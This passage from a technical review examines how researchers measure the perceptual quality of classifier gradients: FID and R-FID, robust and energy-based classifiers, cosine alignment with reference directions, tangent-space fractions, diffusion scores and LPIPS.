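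Another objection by Alfarra's group is less convincing. StyleGAN2, a face generator, has a truncation setting that reduces variety to improve quality. At 0.7, faces looked better and had fewer artefacts than at 1.0, but their FID was 21.81 instead of 2.65. The group took this as a failure of FID, but it may partly be the intended penalty for lack of variety, since truncation makes the faces more alike. In the earlier example, lack of variety alone gave an FID of 0.64.

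Some proposed replacements keep the same features but compare them with different statistics. Barratt and Sharma cite work that favoured two of these, maximum mean discrepancy and the nearest-neighbour test. Maximum mean discrepancy compares two collections through the similarities between individual images, without assuming a normal distribution. The nearest-neighbour test mixes real and generated images and checks whether each image's closest neighbour comes from the same collection. If the collections are indistinguishable, this happens about half the time.

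### Computing FID with robust features

Alfarra and colleagues kept the FID formula but replaced Inception with an adversarially trained version, calling the result R-FID. With their most robust network, imperceptible changes of the size that had raised FID to 7,929 raised R-FID to only 4.5. Adding visible noise or blur to ImageNet photographs raised R-FID steadily, as it should. But R-FID still gave the better-looking truncated faces a worse score, 119.9 compared with 113.8 for the untruncated ones. Alfarra's group acknowledged that they had changed only the features, not the statistics, and that measuring visual quality remained an open problem.

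Separate evidence suggests that robust features are closer to human perception. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested a version of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, against human judgments about which of two pictures looks more like a third. It agreed with people 85.1% of the time before adversarial training and 91.1% afterward. This supports using robust features to compare individual pictures, which is a different task from judging whether a whole collection looks real.

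*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* reports both versions of FID for five ways of editing animal photographs until a standard classifier changes its answer. All five edit the input to a StyleGAN2 generator instead of the pixels:

| Method | FID | R-FID |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 18.5 | 50.1 |
| VSGD | 23.5 | 46.7 |
| RSGD | 12.9 | 37.8 |
| RSGD-C | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| PCG (the paper's own method) | 8.3 | 9.1 |

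The choice of features affects the results. RSGD and RSGD-C are almost tied on FID but almost 10 points apart on R-FID, and REVISE and VSGD swap places. FID and R-FID values can't be compared with each other, because each network's features have their own scale. For example, untruncated StyleGAN2 faces had an FID of 2.65 and an R-FID of 113.8.

PCG's large lead on R-FID is weaker evidence than it seems, because PCG keeps changes small and smooth in the features of a robust ResNet-50, and R-FID is computed from the features of another robust network. The same concern would apply to images made by ascent on a robust classifier. In experiments by Gaziv's group, changes guided by one robust network affected a similar network more easily than they affected people, so scores from a robust version of Inception might not be fully independent of the classifier that guided the images.

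### Robust and energy-based classifiers since 2019

Much of the later work treats a classifier as an energy-based model, which gives every image an energy that is low for probable images and high for improbable ones. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), the energy of image $x$ with label $y$ is minus the class score, so that

$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ cannot be computed in practice, but it does not depend on $x$, so it drops out of the gradient of $\log p(x,y)$. Changing an image to raise a class score therefore also raises the probability the model assigns to that image. Ordinary training does nothing to make the resulting images realistic, so the 2019 method generates images by noisy gradient ascent during training and lowers their probability relative to real photographs.

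*Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) used the same view to explain that adversarial training helps by flattening the energy around real photographs, so nearby images no longer have very different energies. On CIFAR-10, the 2019 energy-based classifier had an FID of 38.4, and JEAT, the robust version from 2021, had 38.24. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached 27.42 with a classifier that correctly labelled 66.3% of test images under attack.

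Yin and colleagues started with existing robust classifiers and gave them a second stage of training. In this stage, they run gradient ascent from photographs of unrelated things, and train the network to distinguish the results from real images of the dataset. Adversarial training continues at the same time. These are some of their results on ImageNet, with two dedicated generators for comparison:

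| Model | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 286.2 | 15.12 |
| Robust wide ResNet | 260.2 | 37.33 |
| Robust ConvNeXt | 27.3 | 44.46 |
| ResNet-50 after second stage | 319.3 | 5.28 |
| Wide ResNet after second stage | 358.0 | 4.94 |
| ConvNeXt after second stage | 310.2 | 3.29 |
| BigGAN-deep | 203.6 | 6.95 |
| VAR-d30-re | 350.2 | 1.73 |

Classifiers can now compete with strong generators on FID, though Santurkar's could not. FID and Inception Score still rank some models differently. The wide ResNet has a higher Inception Score than VAR-d30-re, a large dedicated generator, but its FID is almost three times as high (lower is better). Yin's group suggested that their Inception Scores were high because gradient ascent optimises a classifier's confidence, much as Santurkar's group had argued.

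Yin and colleagues searched for the best number of ascent steps for each network, and for ConvNeXt before the second stage it was zero. That row's FID of 44.46 is therefore presumably that of the starting photographs, which show things outside ImageNet's categories, so the row provides an unintended baseline. Ascent with the robust wide ResNet raised the Inception Score almost tenfold, from 27.3 to 260.2, but improved FID by only 16%, to about 37.

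Robustness does not determine image quality. The wide ResNet resisted attack on 45.9% of test images, compared with 40.0% for the ordinary ResNet-50, but had a much worse FID. A lighter version of the second stage cut the ResNet-50's FID from 15.12 to 6.87 without changing its accuracy under attack (39.96%). *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* also lists EGC, a classifier based on a diffusion model, which had an FID of 6.05 but resisted attack on only 13.6% of test images.

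The second stage trains a network on almost the same procedure that the test uses. A low FID afterwards shows that training can make a classifier's gradients lead to realistic images, but it is not evidence that adversarial training alone does so.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Comparing classifiers by these scores requires using the same starting images. Jiang and colleagues report two results on CIFAR-10 for WEAT, a robust classifier from 2024. Its FID was 30.74 with starting images built by principal component analysis, which combines the main patterns of variation in the training images. With the type of starting image that Jiang's group used for their own models, the FID was 177.92, and the Inception Score fell from 8.97 to 3.50. The first result comes from an earlier paper, whose ascent procedure may have differed in other ways. Even so, the gap is far larger than most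 differences between classifiers. Reporting the FID of the starting images as well would show how much the gradients contributed.

The FID also depends on which output the researcher differentiates. Images made with one of Yin's CIFAR-10 networks had an FID of 9.07 when gradient ascent increased the score of a chosen class, and 20.57 when it increased a combination of all the class scores that represents the probability of an image regardless of class.

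A comparison of two classifiers also needs to use the same rater, reference photographs, resolution and number of images per category for both. BigGAN's Inception Score was 233.1 at 256 by 256 pixels but 166.5 at 128 by 128. Published Inception Scores for real ImageNet photographs include about 63 (Barratt and Sharma), 251 (Alfarra) and 332 (Santurkar), so scores from different papers are hardly comparable.

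The number and length of steps are harder to settle. A single setting for both classifiers may suit one but change the other's images too much, while tuning the setting for each classifier hides how sensitive its gradients are to the stopping point. It is better to report results over a range of total changes, as with the steering rate. Yin and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 photographs. They altered each photograph toward another category and plotted both FID and the classifier's confidence in the target. RATIO, an earlier robust classifier, reached 89% confidence after a change of length 8, with an FID of 43.18. Their own network reached a similar confidence after a change of length 4, with an FID of 25.53. This comparison assumes that 89% means the same thing for both networks, because each network's confidence was its own output.

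## Comparing the gradient with a reference direction

Some measures need neither human responses nor generated images. Researchers take a direction they regard as the right answer for a given photograph, and calculate how closely the gradient agrees with it. The usual measure of agreement is cosine similarity. For a gradient $v$ and a reference direction $u$, it is

$$\cos(v,u)=\frac{v\cdot u}{\|v\|_2\,\|u\|_2},$$

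where $v\cdot u$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Their lengths make no difference. Two random directions in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.1 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. It would still be a poor match, because the squared cosine is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the reference, in this case 1%.

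The arithmetic is easy, but researchers disagree about which reference to use.

### The photograph as its own reference

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, noticed that structures from a photograph reappear in a robust model's gradient map. They therefore compared the gradient with the photograph itself. If $i$ is the predicted category, their alignment is

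$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot\nabla f_i(x)|}{\|\nabla f_i(x)\|_2}=\|x\|_2\,\big|\cos\big(x,\nabla f_i(x)\big)\big|.$$

They chose this formula because, for the simplest classifiers, it equals the distance to the decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier chooses between two categories by the sign of $3x_1+4x_2$. Its gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. For the image (2, 1), the score is 10 and the gradient's length is 5, so the alignment is 2. The nearest point with a score of zero is (0.8, −0.6), which is also 2 away from the image.

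A constant term breaks the equality. If the score is $3x_1+4x_2-9$, the boundary is only 0.2 away, but the alignment is still 2. Neural networks contain many such constants, called biases. Etmann and colleagues proved that in most common networks a class score is the sum of $x\cdot\nabla f_i(x)$ and a contribution from the biases. Let $h$ be the gradient of the gap between the predicted category's score and that of its closest rival, and $\beta$ the biases' contribution to that gap. The robustness at $x$, estimated by treating the network as linear near $x$, then satisfies

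$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\frac{|x\cdot h|}{\|h\|_2}+\frac{|\beta|}{\|h\|_2}.$$

When the bias term is small, a very robust network must have a well-aligned gradient. But a well-aligned gradient doesn't guarantee that the network is very robust, as the example with −9 shows. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the same distance formula to show that robustness cannot exceed the length of the image plus a bound on the bias term.

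To test the theory, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and seven versions of ResNet50 on ImageNet, penalising large loss gradients to different degrees. They attacked each network on 1,000 images. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness. On the digits, it rose and then levelled off at about the point where the biases began to dominate the gap between class scores.

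Across individual images, alignment and robustness were highly correlated on the digits but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. The median of the signed value $x\cdot\nabla f_i(x)$ was also close to zero on ImageNet, so the gradient pointed away from the photograph about as often as toward it. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the rising median alignment reflects a wider spread in both directions rather than a growing tendency for the gradient to resemble the photograph.

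The photograph $x$ is also probably a poor reference direction. A small step along $x$ multiplies every pixel value by the same factor, so it only makes the picture brighter. The reference is also the same for every category, although making a dog look more like a cat requires different changes from making it look more like a truck.

The absolute cosine between image and gradient also depends on how a computer stores the picture. For a two-pixel image (0.9, 0.1) and a classifier that responds only to the second pixel, it is 0.11. Storing the same picture as a photographic negative, (0.1, 0.9), and adapting the classifier to give the same answers raises it to 0.99. Etmann and colleagues acknowledged that alignment depends on the colour space, shifts and normalisation, and cautioned against equating it with interpretability.

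Their theory remains a standard reference, and Lunk and colleagues list it among the explanations for robust models' clearer gradient maps. In *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) cited the link between alignment and robustness as a reason to examine gradient maps, but they compared the maps with the photographs by eye instead of calculating the alignment.

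### Directions toward another category

Ganz and colleagues needed a reference for every combination of photograph and target category, because they wanted to train classifiers to have aligned gradients. Three of their references start from a picture $r_t$ that represents the target category $t$, and use the direction $r_t-x$ from the photograph to that picture. They differ in the choice of $r_t$:

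- one image: an arbitrary training photograph of the target category, the same one for every $x$;
- class mean: the average of all training photographs in the category;
- nearest neighbour: the photograph closest to $x$ in pixel distance, out of a limited sample from the category.

The steering experiments give a reason to doubt the one-image reference. Moving a photograph in this direction blends it with the chosen picture, as Gaziv's group did for their baseline. Blending did not affect people's reports at lengths where a robust model's changes did. A gradient could therefore match the one-image reference perfectly and still not help change what people see.

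The fourth reference comes from a diffusion model. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

$$\nabla\log p(t\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid t)-\nabla\log p(x).$$

The left side is the gradient of the log probability that the best possible classifier would assign to category $t$. A diffusion model can estimate both scores on the right, one for images of category $t$ and one for images in general. Ganz and colleagues trained a single model to estimate both by adding an eleventh label, meaning "no category", to CIFAR-10's ten.

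This reference has the best theoretical justification of the four, but it requires choosing a noise level, because diffusion models estimate scores for noisy images and the classifier is given clean ones. With too little noise, the two scores are almost identical and their difference looks meaningless, and with too much, the difference has little to do with the photograph. Ganz and colleagues chose intermediate levels, which gave results that looked meaningful. Srinivas and colleagues also chose the noise levels for their score estimates by visual quality, before making any comparison with a classifier. Both references therefore depend partly on the visual judgment that a numerical measure was meant to replace.

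### Training toward each reference

To train a classifier toward the references $u_t(x)$, Ganz and colleagues added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_t\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla f_t(x),\,u_t(x)\big)\Big].$$

The sum covers all categories, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The classifier never saw a perturbed image in training. They then tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, allowing a total change of length 0.5. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer classified correctly:

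| Training | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | Transformer, clean | Transformer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6 | 0.0 | 80.5 | 0.9 |
| One image | 79.5 | 46.6 | 78.1 | 15.5 |
| Class mean | 81.4 | 47.3 | 79.0 | 13.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.7 | 42.1 | 79.0 | 13.9 |
| Score difference | 78.6 | 55.4 | 85.8 | 61.0 |
| Adversarial training | 86.8 | 60.8 | 72.8 | 43.0 |

On ResNet-18, training the gradients toward a reference direction raised accuracy under attack from 0% to between 42% and 55%. This is strong evidence that training the direction of a network's gradients can make it robust, but much weaker evidence about which direction is correct.

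All four references worked on ResNet-18, even though one was an arbitrary photograph. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the class mean even beat adversarial training, by 58.9% to 46.0%. Robustness evidently doesn't require an accurate reference, so robustness can't be used to identify one. The ranking of the three simple references also changed between networks, with the class mean the best of them on ResNet-18 and the worst on the transformer.

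The score difference did best on both networks, but Ganz and colleagues had tuned $\lambda$ separately for each reference. They used 0.2 for the three simple references and 1.5 for the score difference on ResNet-18, and 0.1 and 3 respectively on the transformer. In a separate test, raising $\lambda$ for the score difference made the classifier more robust, so some of the score difference's lead may come from a stronger penalty.

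In their view, better references should get higher weights. There is a mathematical reason to think that simple references can't be given much weight. If the gradient of a class score always pointed exactly at one fixed picture, the score could depend only on the distance to that picture. The classifier would have to recognise cats by comparing each photograph, pixel by pixel, with a single template. A large weight $\lambda$ would push the classifier toward doing this and presumably ruin its accuracy.

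The table shows robustness, not whether the gradients mean anything to people. Ganz and colleagues judged that only by eye, and thought the score difference gave the best gradient-ascent images on the transformer.

One of their smaller experiments suggests why even crude references help. They generated two-dimensional data in which every point lay on the line $x_2=2x_1$, with clusters from two categories alternating along it. The direction between any two points runs along the line, so training the gradient toward a nearest neighbour discourages it from pointing off the line. The resulting classifier was 75.5% accurate under attack, compared with 0% after standard training. Natural photographs lie on a curved manifold, so the difference between two of them need not lie in the tangent space. Even so, all four references may have worked partly by suppressing gradient components that lead away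 from natural images.

### The fraction in the tangent space

Bordt and colleagues measured this tendency directly, without choosing a single correct direction. If $P_x v$ is the part of a gradient $v$ that lies in the tangent space at $x$, their measure is

$$\text{fraction in tangent space}=\frac{\|P_x v\|_2}{\|v\|_2}.$$

The ratio is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the closest direction in the tangent space. It is 1 when the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 when it is perpendicular to that space. The thesis *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) uses the reciprocal, for which 1 is best and larger values are worse, because the reciprocal was more stable in training than the cosine.

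Bordt and colleagues found the tangent space by training an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into $k$ numbers and rebuilds the picture from them. Slightly changing one of these numbers changes the rebuilt picture in a particular direction, and the $k$ directions span the tangent space. For handwritten digits, they used pictures that the autoencoder had generated, so they knew the tangent space exactly. For photographs, they used the autoencoder's reconstructions.

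The baseline fraction, for a random vector, is about $\sqrt{k/d}$ because the vector's squared length is, on average, spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions. For the digits, $k=10$ and $d=1{,}024$, so the baseline is about 0.10. The average fraction was 0.31 for a standard network's gradients and 0.68 for an adversarially trained network's. Adversarial training also raised the average fraction on the other three datasets used to compare the two kinds of network.

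A fraction of 0.68 seems to suggest that about two thirds of the gradient lies in the tangent space. Srinivas and colleagues define on-manifold alignment by squared length instead, as the share that lies outside:

$$\frac{\|v-P_xv\|_2^2}{\|v\|_2^2}=1-\left(\frac{\|P_xv\|_2}{\|v\|_2}\right)^2.$$

Zero is a perfect result on this version. The digit results convert as follows, for a gradient with the average fraction:

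| Direction | Fraction in tangent space | Squared length inside | Squared length outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.10 | 1% | 99% |
| Standard network's gradient | 0.31 | 10% | 90% |
| Robust network's gradient | 0.68 | 46% | 54% |

The robust gradient is strongly weighted toward natural changes, even though more than half of its squared length is outside the tangent space, because the tangent space has only 10 of the 1,024 dimensions. Per dimension, the robust gradient has about 87 times as much squared length inside the tangent space as outside it, compared with 11 times for the standard gradient.

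Srinivas and colleagues proved that the squared version also describes how the output responds to very weak random noise added to an image. It equals the mean squared change in output caused by the part of the noise outside the tangent space, as a share of the mean squared change caused by all of the noise. A classifier therefore has most of its gradient inside the tangent space exactly when it is relatively insensitive to unnatural changes.

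They also suggested why robust training favours it. Robust training discourages sensitivity in every direction, but the classifier needs some sensitivity to natural changes to tell categories apart. It can lose its sensitivity to unnatural changes and still do so. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, moderately robust training made networks less sensitive to noise outside the tangent space and left their sensitivity to noise inside it roughly constant. Stronger training reduced both, and accuracy fell steeply. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous proof that robust training must have this effect.

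*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* cites this account as a reason for using robust networks, stating that robustness forces their gradients to lie approximately in the tangent space. However, 54% of the gradients' squared length was outside the tangent space in the digit experiment, so "approximately" overstates how closely they lie to it.

Fractions from different datasets aren't comparable without their random baselines, which depend on the size of the autoencoder's code. If the code had as many dimensions as the input ($k=d$), every vector would have a fraction of 1. Bordt and colleagues used 144 dimensions for CIFAR-10, which makes the baseline about 0.22. The plain gradients in their CIFAR-10 user study averaged 0.27, hardly better than random. When they enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, the fractions fell for every method, although the digits had not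 changed.

More recent work suggests that alignment with the tangent space is also relevant to privacy. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) studies attacks that use a classifier's gradients and an image generator to reconstruct private training data. It links greater alignment between the gradients and the generator's tangent space to greater vulnerability. It also describes how to train classifiers for higher alignment, using the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion to estimate the tangent space.

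### Perfect results from the wrong direction

A random direction within the tangent space has a fraction of 1, although it contains no information about any network's decisions. Bordt and colleagues therefore concluded that a high fraction is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

Another of their examples casts doubt on whether it is necessary. The data lie along a path, half of which runs parallel to the first coordinate and half perpendicular to it. The category depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive. The gradient of a classifier that makes no mistakes points along the first coordinate everywhere, so its fraction is 1 on the parallel half and 0 on the perpendicular half. They used this to prove that high accuracy doesn't guarantee alignment. But even where its fraction is 0, the gradient identifies the only feature that determines the category.

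Diffusion scores can also mislead, even when they are estimated perfectly. Suppose images have two features and show cats and dogs equally often. Each category is normally distributed with variance 1 in both features, centred on (1, 0) for cats and (−1, 0) for dogs. The image to explain is at (1, 3).

Only the first feature distinguishes the categories. The best possible classifier gives "cat" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2x_1})$, or 88% here, and the gradient of its log probability is (0.24, 0). The score of the cat category is the direction from the image to the centre of that category, (1, 0) − (1, 3) = (0, −3). The gradient and the score are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0, and a classifier with perfect gradients would do no better on this comparison than random noise.

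| Reference | Direction for "cat" | Cosine with best gradient | Direction for "dog" | Cosine with best gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image itself | (1, 3) | 0.32 | (1, 3) | −0.32 |
| Class mean minus image | (0, −3) | 0 | (−2, −3) | 0.55 |
| Score of the category | (0, −3) | 0 | (−2, −3) | 0.55 |
| Difference of scores | (0.24, 0) | 1 | (−1.76, 0) | 1 |

The class mean and the category's score coincide here only because the distributions are simple. The one-image and nearest-neighbour references could point in almost any direction, depending on the sample.

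The image is unusual in its second feature, and the cat score correctly gives the quickest way to make it a more typical cat. If that feature were overexposure, people might find the correction meaningful, even though overexposure doesn't distinguish cats from dogs.

Srinivas and colleagues justified using the category's score as a proxy for the best classifier's gradient by noting that both lie on the same data manifold. This is a weak guarantee, because two vectors can easily be perpendicular in the 128-dimensional tangent space they estimated for CIFAR-10.

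The problem may be worse for real images. Bordt and colleagues pointed out that probability can fall very quickly away from the manifold, so the score at a point slightly off the manifold mostly points back toward it. This component is the same for every category. They proposed removing it by dividing $p(x\mid t)$ by $p(x)$ before taking the logarithm, which is equivalent to taking the difference of scores, as Ganz's group later did.

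### Signal and distractor

The second feature in the example is like an irrelevant background in a photograph. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image's pixels into the signal, which carries information about the category, and the distractor, which is the rest. Formally, a mask $m(x)$ assigns each pixel a 1 for signal or a 0 for distractor. The distractor's distribution must be the same for every category. Among the masks that satisfy this, they choose the one that marks the fewest pixels as signal.

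They then showed that the best possible classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor. The gradient of its log probability is

$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

On the background pixels, every category's score has the same value, which one can call $b$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the right side is $b-b=0$. (Strictly, this also requires that the background gives no extra information about the category once the object is known.)

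In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, with "cat" as the target, the references treat the lawn very differently:

| Reference | Treatment of the lawn |
|---|---|
| Image itself | Includes all of it |
| One image | Subtracts it and adds the background of the chosen cat photograph |
| Class mean | Subtracts it and adds a blurred average of cat backgrounds |
| Nearest neighbour | Subtracts it and adds a background that is probably similar in colour |
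| Score of the category | Makes it more typical |
| Difference of scores | Cancels it, if lawns are equally common behind every category |
| Tangent-space fraction | Accepts any natural change to it |

These differences can affect the cosine more than the object does. Suppose the dog accounts for a quarter of the photograph's squared length. A gradient that exactly reproduced only the dog would have a cosine of 0.5 with the image, compared with 0.87 for one that exactly reproduced only the lawn. Ganz and colleagues saw the same problem in their three simple references, which showed faint outlines of both pictures. The difference of scores was concentrated on the object, as were the gradients of an adversarially trained network.

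*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* uses bounding boxes and outlines of objects to guide a classifier's gradient maps during training. The boxes and outlines exclude most or all of the background, but they do not show which way any pixel should change.

To test whether robust networks ignore distractors, Srinivas and colleagues placed the letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit, then added noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive. The result supports their theory, but the letter always had the same shape, which made it much easier to ignore than the background of a photograph.

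Photographs also rarely have a background that is unrelated to the category. Ships are usually on water, so water is evidence for "ship", and the best possible classifier would use it. The water would count as signal under the formal definition, and the difference of scores would include it, although someone asked to mark the ship would leave it out. Srinivas and colleagues recognised that a varied dataset may have no distractor, in which case even the best classifier's gradient could cover the whole picture and be hard to interpret.

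## Comparing gradient maps as pictures with learned similarity metrics

Cosine similarity compares two vectors entry by entry, which can be too strict. If a gradient map outlines an object with a thin line and the reference has the same line one pixel further left, the lines may not overlap. Their cosine similarity is then close to zero, although the two pictures look almost the same. Learned similarity metrics instead compare the activations that the two pictures produce inside a neural network. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018).

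### How LPIPS works

LPIPS calculates the distance between two pictures in four steps:

1. Pass both pictures through a network that has learned to classify photographs, and record its activations at several layers. Each layer has a grid of positions, and at each position many channels respond to different patterns, such as edges. The five layers used in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, have 1,152 channels in total.
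2. At each position, divide the list of channel activations by its length, so that only their proportions matter.
3. Subtract one picture's normalised activations from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, and square the result.
4. Add up the squares over the channels, average over the positions in each layer, and add up the layers.

In symbols, if $\hat y^{\,l}_p$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_{0,p}$ are the normalised activations of pictures $x$ and $x_0$ at position $p$ of layer $l$, which has $N_l$ positions and channel weights $w_l$, then

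$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_p\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_p-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,p})\big\|_2^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A distance of 0 means that the network's weighted activations are identical.

For example, a single position with two channels might have activations (3, 4) for one picture and (8, 6) for the other. Normalising gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 if both channels have a weight of 1, or 0.04 if the second has a weight of 0 instead.

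Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from human judgments and left the network unchanged. They did not allow negative weights, because a larger difference in some channel should not make two pictures count as more similar. About half of the weights learned for AlexNet ended up at zero.

### The human judgments behind LPIPS

The judgments come from BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), a dataset that contains about 484,000 of them. In its main task, a participant sees a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two altered versions, and chooses the version closer to the original. People took about three seconds per choice. Some alterations were artificial distortions, such as noise, blur, compression and the typical errors of neural networks. Others came from real programs that sharpen, enlarge or colour pictures or create new video frames. Papers such as *Not Too Generative,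 Not Too Discriminative* still use BAPPS to test low-level similarity.

Zhang and colleagues scored a metric by the share of people who made the same choice as the metric. If four out of five people choose the first version, a metric that also selects it scores 80%. A person who chooses the first version with 80% probability would score $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ on average. Human consistency is this expected human score averaged over all trials.

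| Judge | Artificial distortions | Output of real programs | All six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 82.6% | 69.5% | 73.9% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78.7% | 65.3% | 69.8% |
| AlexNet with equal weights | 76.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| Network with random weights | 70.6% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| Pixel-by-pixel distance | 68.9% | 60.3% | 63.2% |

Guessing would score 50%. LPIPS is clearly better than comparing pixels, and most of the improvement comes from the network's training on photographs rather than the learned weights. LPIPS's result on artificial distortions somewhat overstates how well it works in general, because Zhang's group fitted the weights to the same kinds of distortion.

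In a second test, people saw two patches one after the other and said whether they were the same. Across metrics, results on the two tests correlated at 0.93, so the first test was probably not just measuring what participants took "closer" to mean.

Replacing AlexNet with a newer, more accurate classifier would not necessarily improve the metric. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that features from more accurate classifiers can match human judgments less well on BAPPS.

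### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model's score

Srinivas and colleagues treated a classifier's gradient and a diffusion model's score at the same photograph as pictures and compared them using LPIPS with AlexNet. They reported one minus the distance, so higher values mean greater similarity. They used the score at a noise level of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 for ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

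All the classifiers were ResNet-18s, small convolutional networks. The researchers made the CIFAR-10 classifiers robust by penalising large gradients, by randomized smoothing or by adversarial training, and varied each method's strength from weak to extreme. They repeated the training with ten random seeds. They also trained classifiers on ImageNet-64, and used existing robust classifiers for full-size ImageNet.

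With all three methods on CIFAR-10, similarity to the score rose gradually with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level, and then fell. It also rose with robustness on both versions of ImageNet. The researchers trained some extremely robust models on ImageNet-64, and both similarity and accuracy fell for those models. Srinivas's group called the three stages weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. "Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible one. In their account, excessive robustness begins when training also reduces sensitivity to natural changes.

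The curve recurs across methods and seeds, which is good evidence that it is real, but the cause of the peak is less clear. A score computed at a higher noise level describes coarser structure. If stronger robust training also makes gradients coarser, the peak could simply be where the gradients and the score are equally coarse. Repeating the comparison at several noise levels would show whether the peak moves.

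Srinivas and colleagues checked the results by eye. They displayed gradient maps from all three stages, with the LPIPS result printed above each, and judged that only the maps near the peak were perceptually aligned. This check is weak because they expected a particular outcome and could see the LPIPS results.

They justified using LPIPS by citing Zhang's evidence that it matches human perception. They listed two limitations, the lack of a rigorous proof and the use of the score as a proxy, and neither concerns LPIPS.

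### Why the human data may not apply

The objection to relying on that evidence has four premises:

1. LPIPS counts as a measure of human perception because it agreed with people's choices in BAPPS.
2. In BAPPS, people compared patches of photographs with altered versions of the same patches.
3. A gradient map is not a photograph, and neither is a diffusion model's score. When displayed with their signs intact, both typically show outlines or speckle on a grey background, and neither is an altered copy of the other.
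4. A metric that agrees with people about one kind of picture may not agree with them about another.

It follows that LPIPS's agreement with people about gradient maps is unknown.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, and Zhang's results support the fourth. Training all of AlexNet on human judgments, instead of just the channel weights, raised agreement on artificial distortions from 78.7% to 80.6% but lowered agreement on the output of real programs from 65.3% to 64.3%. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) provides another example, reporting that most similarity metrics did poorly on pictures of textures, such as leaves or brick walls, even though many did well on ordinary photographs.

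Picture size may matter as well. For a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, each of AlexNet's last three layers has a three by three grid of positions. A CIFAR-10 gradient map is only 32 by 32 pixels, so each of those layers has a single position unless the researcher enlarges the map first.

Zhang's group also used small patches in BAPPS so that people would concentrate on low-level similarity instead of recognisable content. Whether a gradient map shows a meaningful part of a dog is largely a question about content, which BAPPS was designed not to test.

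LPIPS may still be accurate on gradient maps. Its early layers respond to edges, so it can probably distinguish a clear outline from speckle, and people would probably make the same distinction. The initial rise in similarity is therefore fairly believable. The peak and the decline depend on finer comparisons between maps that all have some structure, and the lack of human data is a bigger problem for those comparisons.

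### Rescaling, signs and small changes

LPIPS takes pictures as input, so its result depends on how a researcher turns the gradient into a picture. For example, a single extreme value can leave the rest of the map almost uniform after rescaling unless the researcher clips it first. A study could check for this dependence by reporting LPIPS under two or three rescaling rules.

Reversing a gradient's sign turns its map into a photographic negative. The cosine similarity between the two is −1, the lowest possible value, but LPIPS has no value that means "opposite". AlexNet's activations are never negative, so after normalisation two sets of activations can be perpendicular but not opposite. If one channel detects light-to-dark edges and another detects dark-to-light edges, a map might activate them as (1, 0) and its negative as (0, 1). With equal weights, the distance is 2, the same as for two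 unrelated patterns. If a single channel responds to both kinds of edge, the distance is 0. A reversed gradient could therefore get a better LPIPS result than an unrelated one, because its edges are in the right places.

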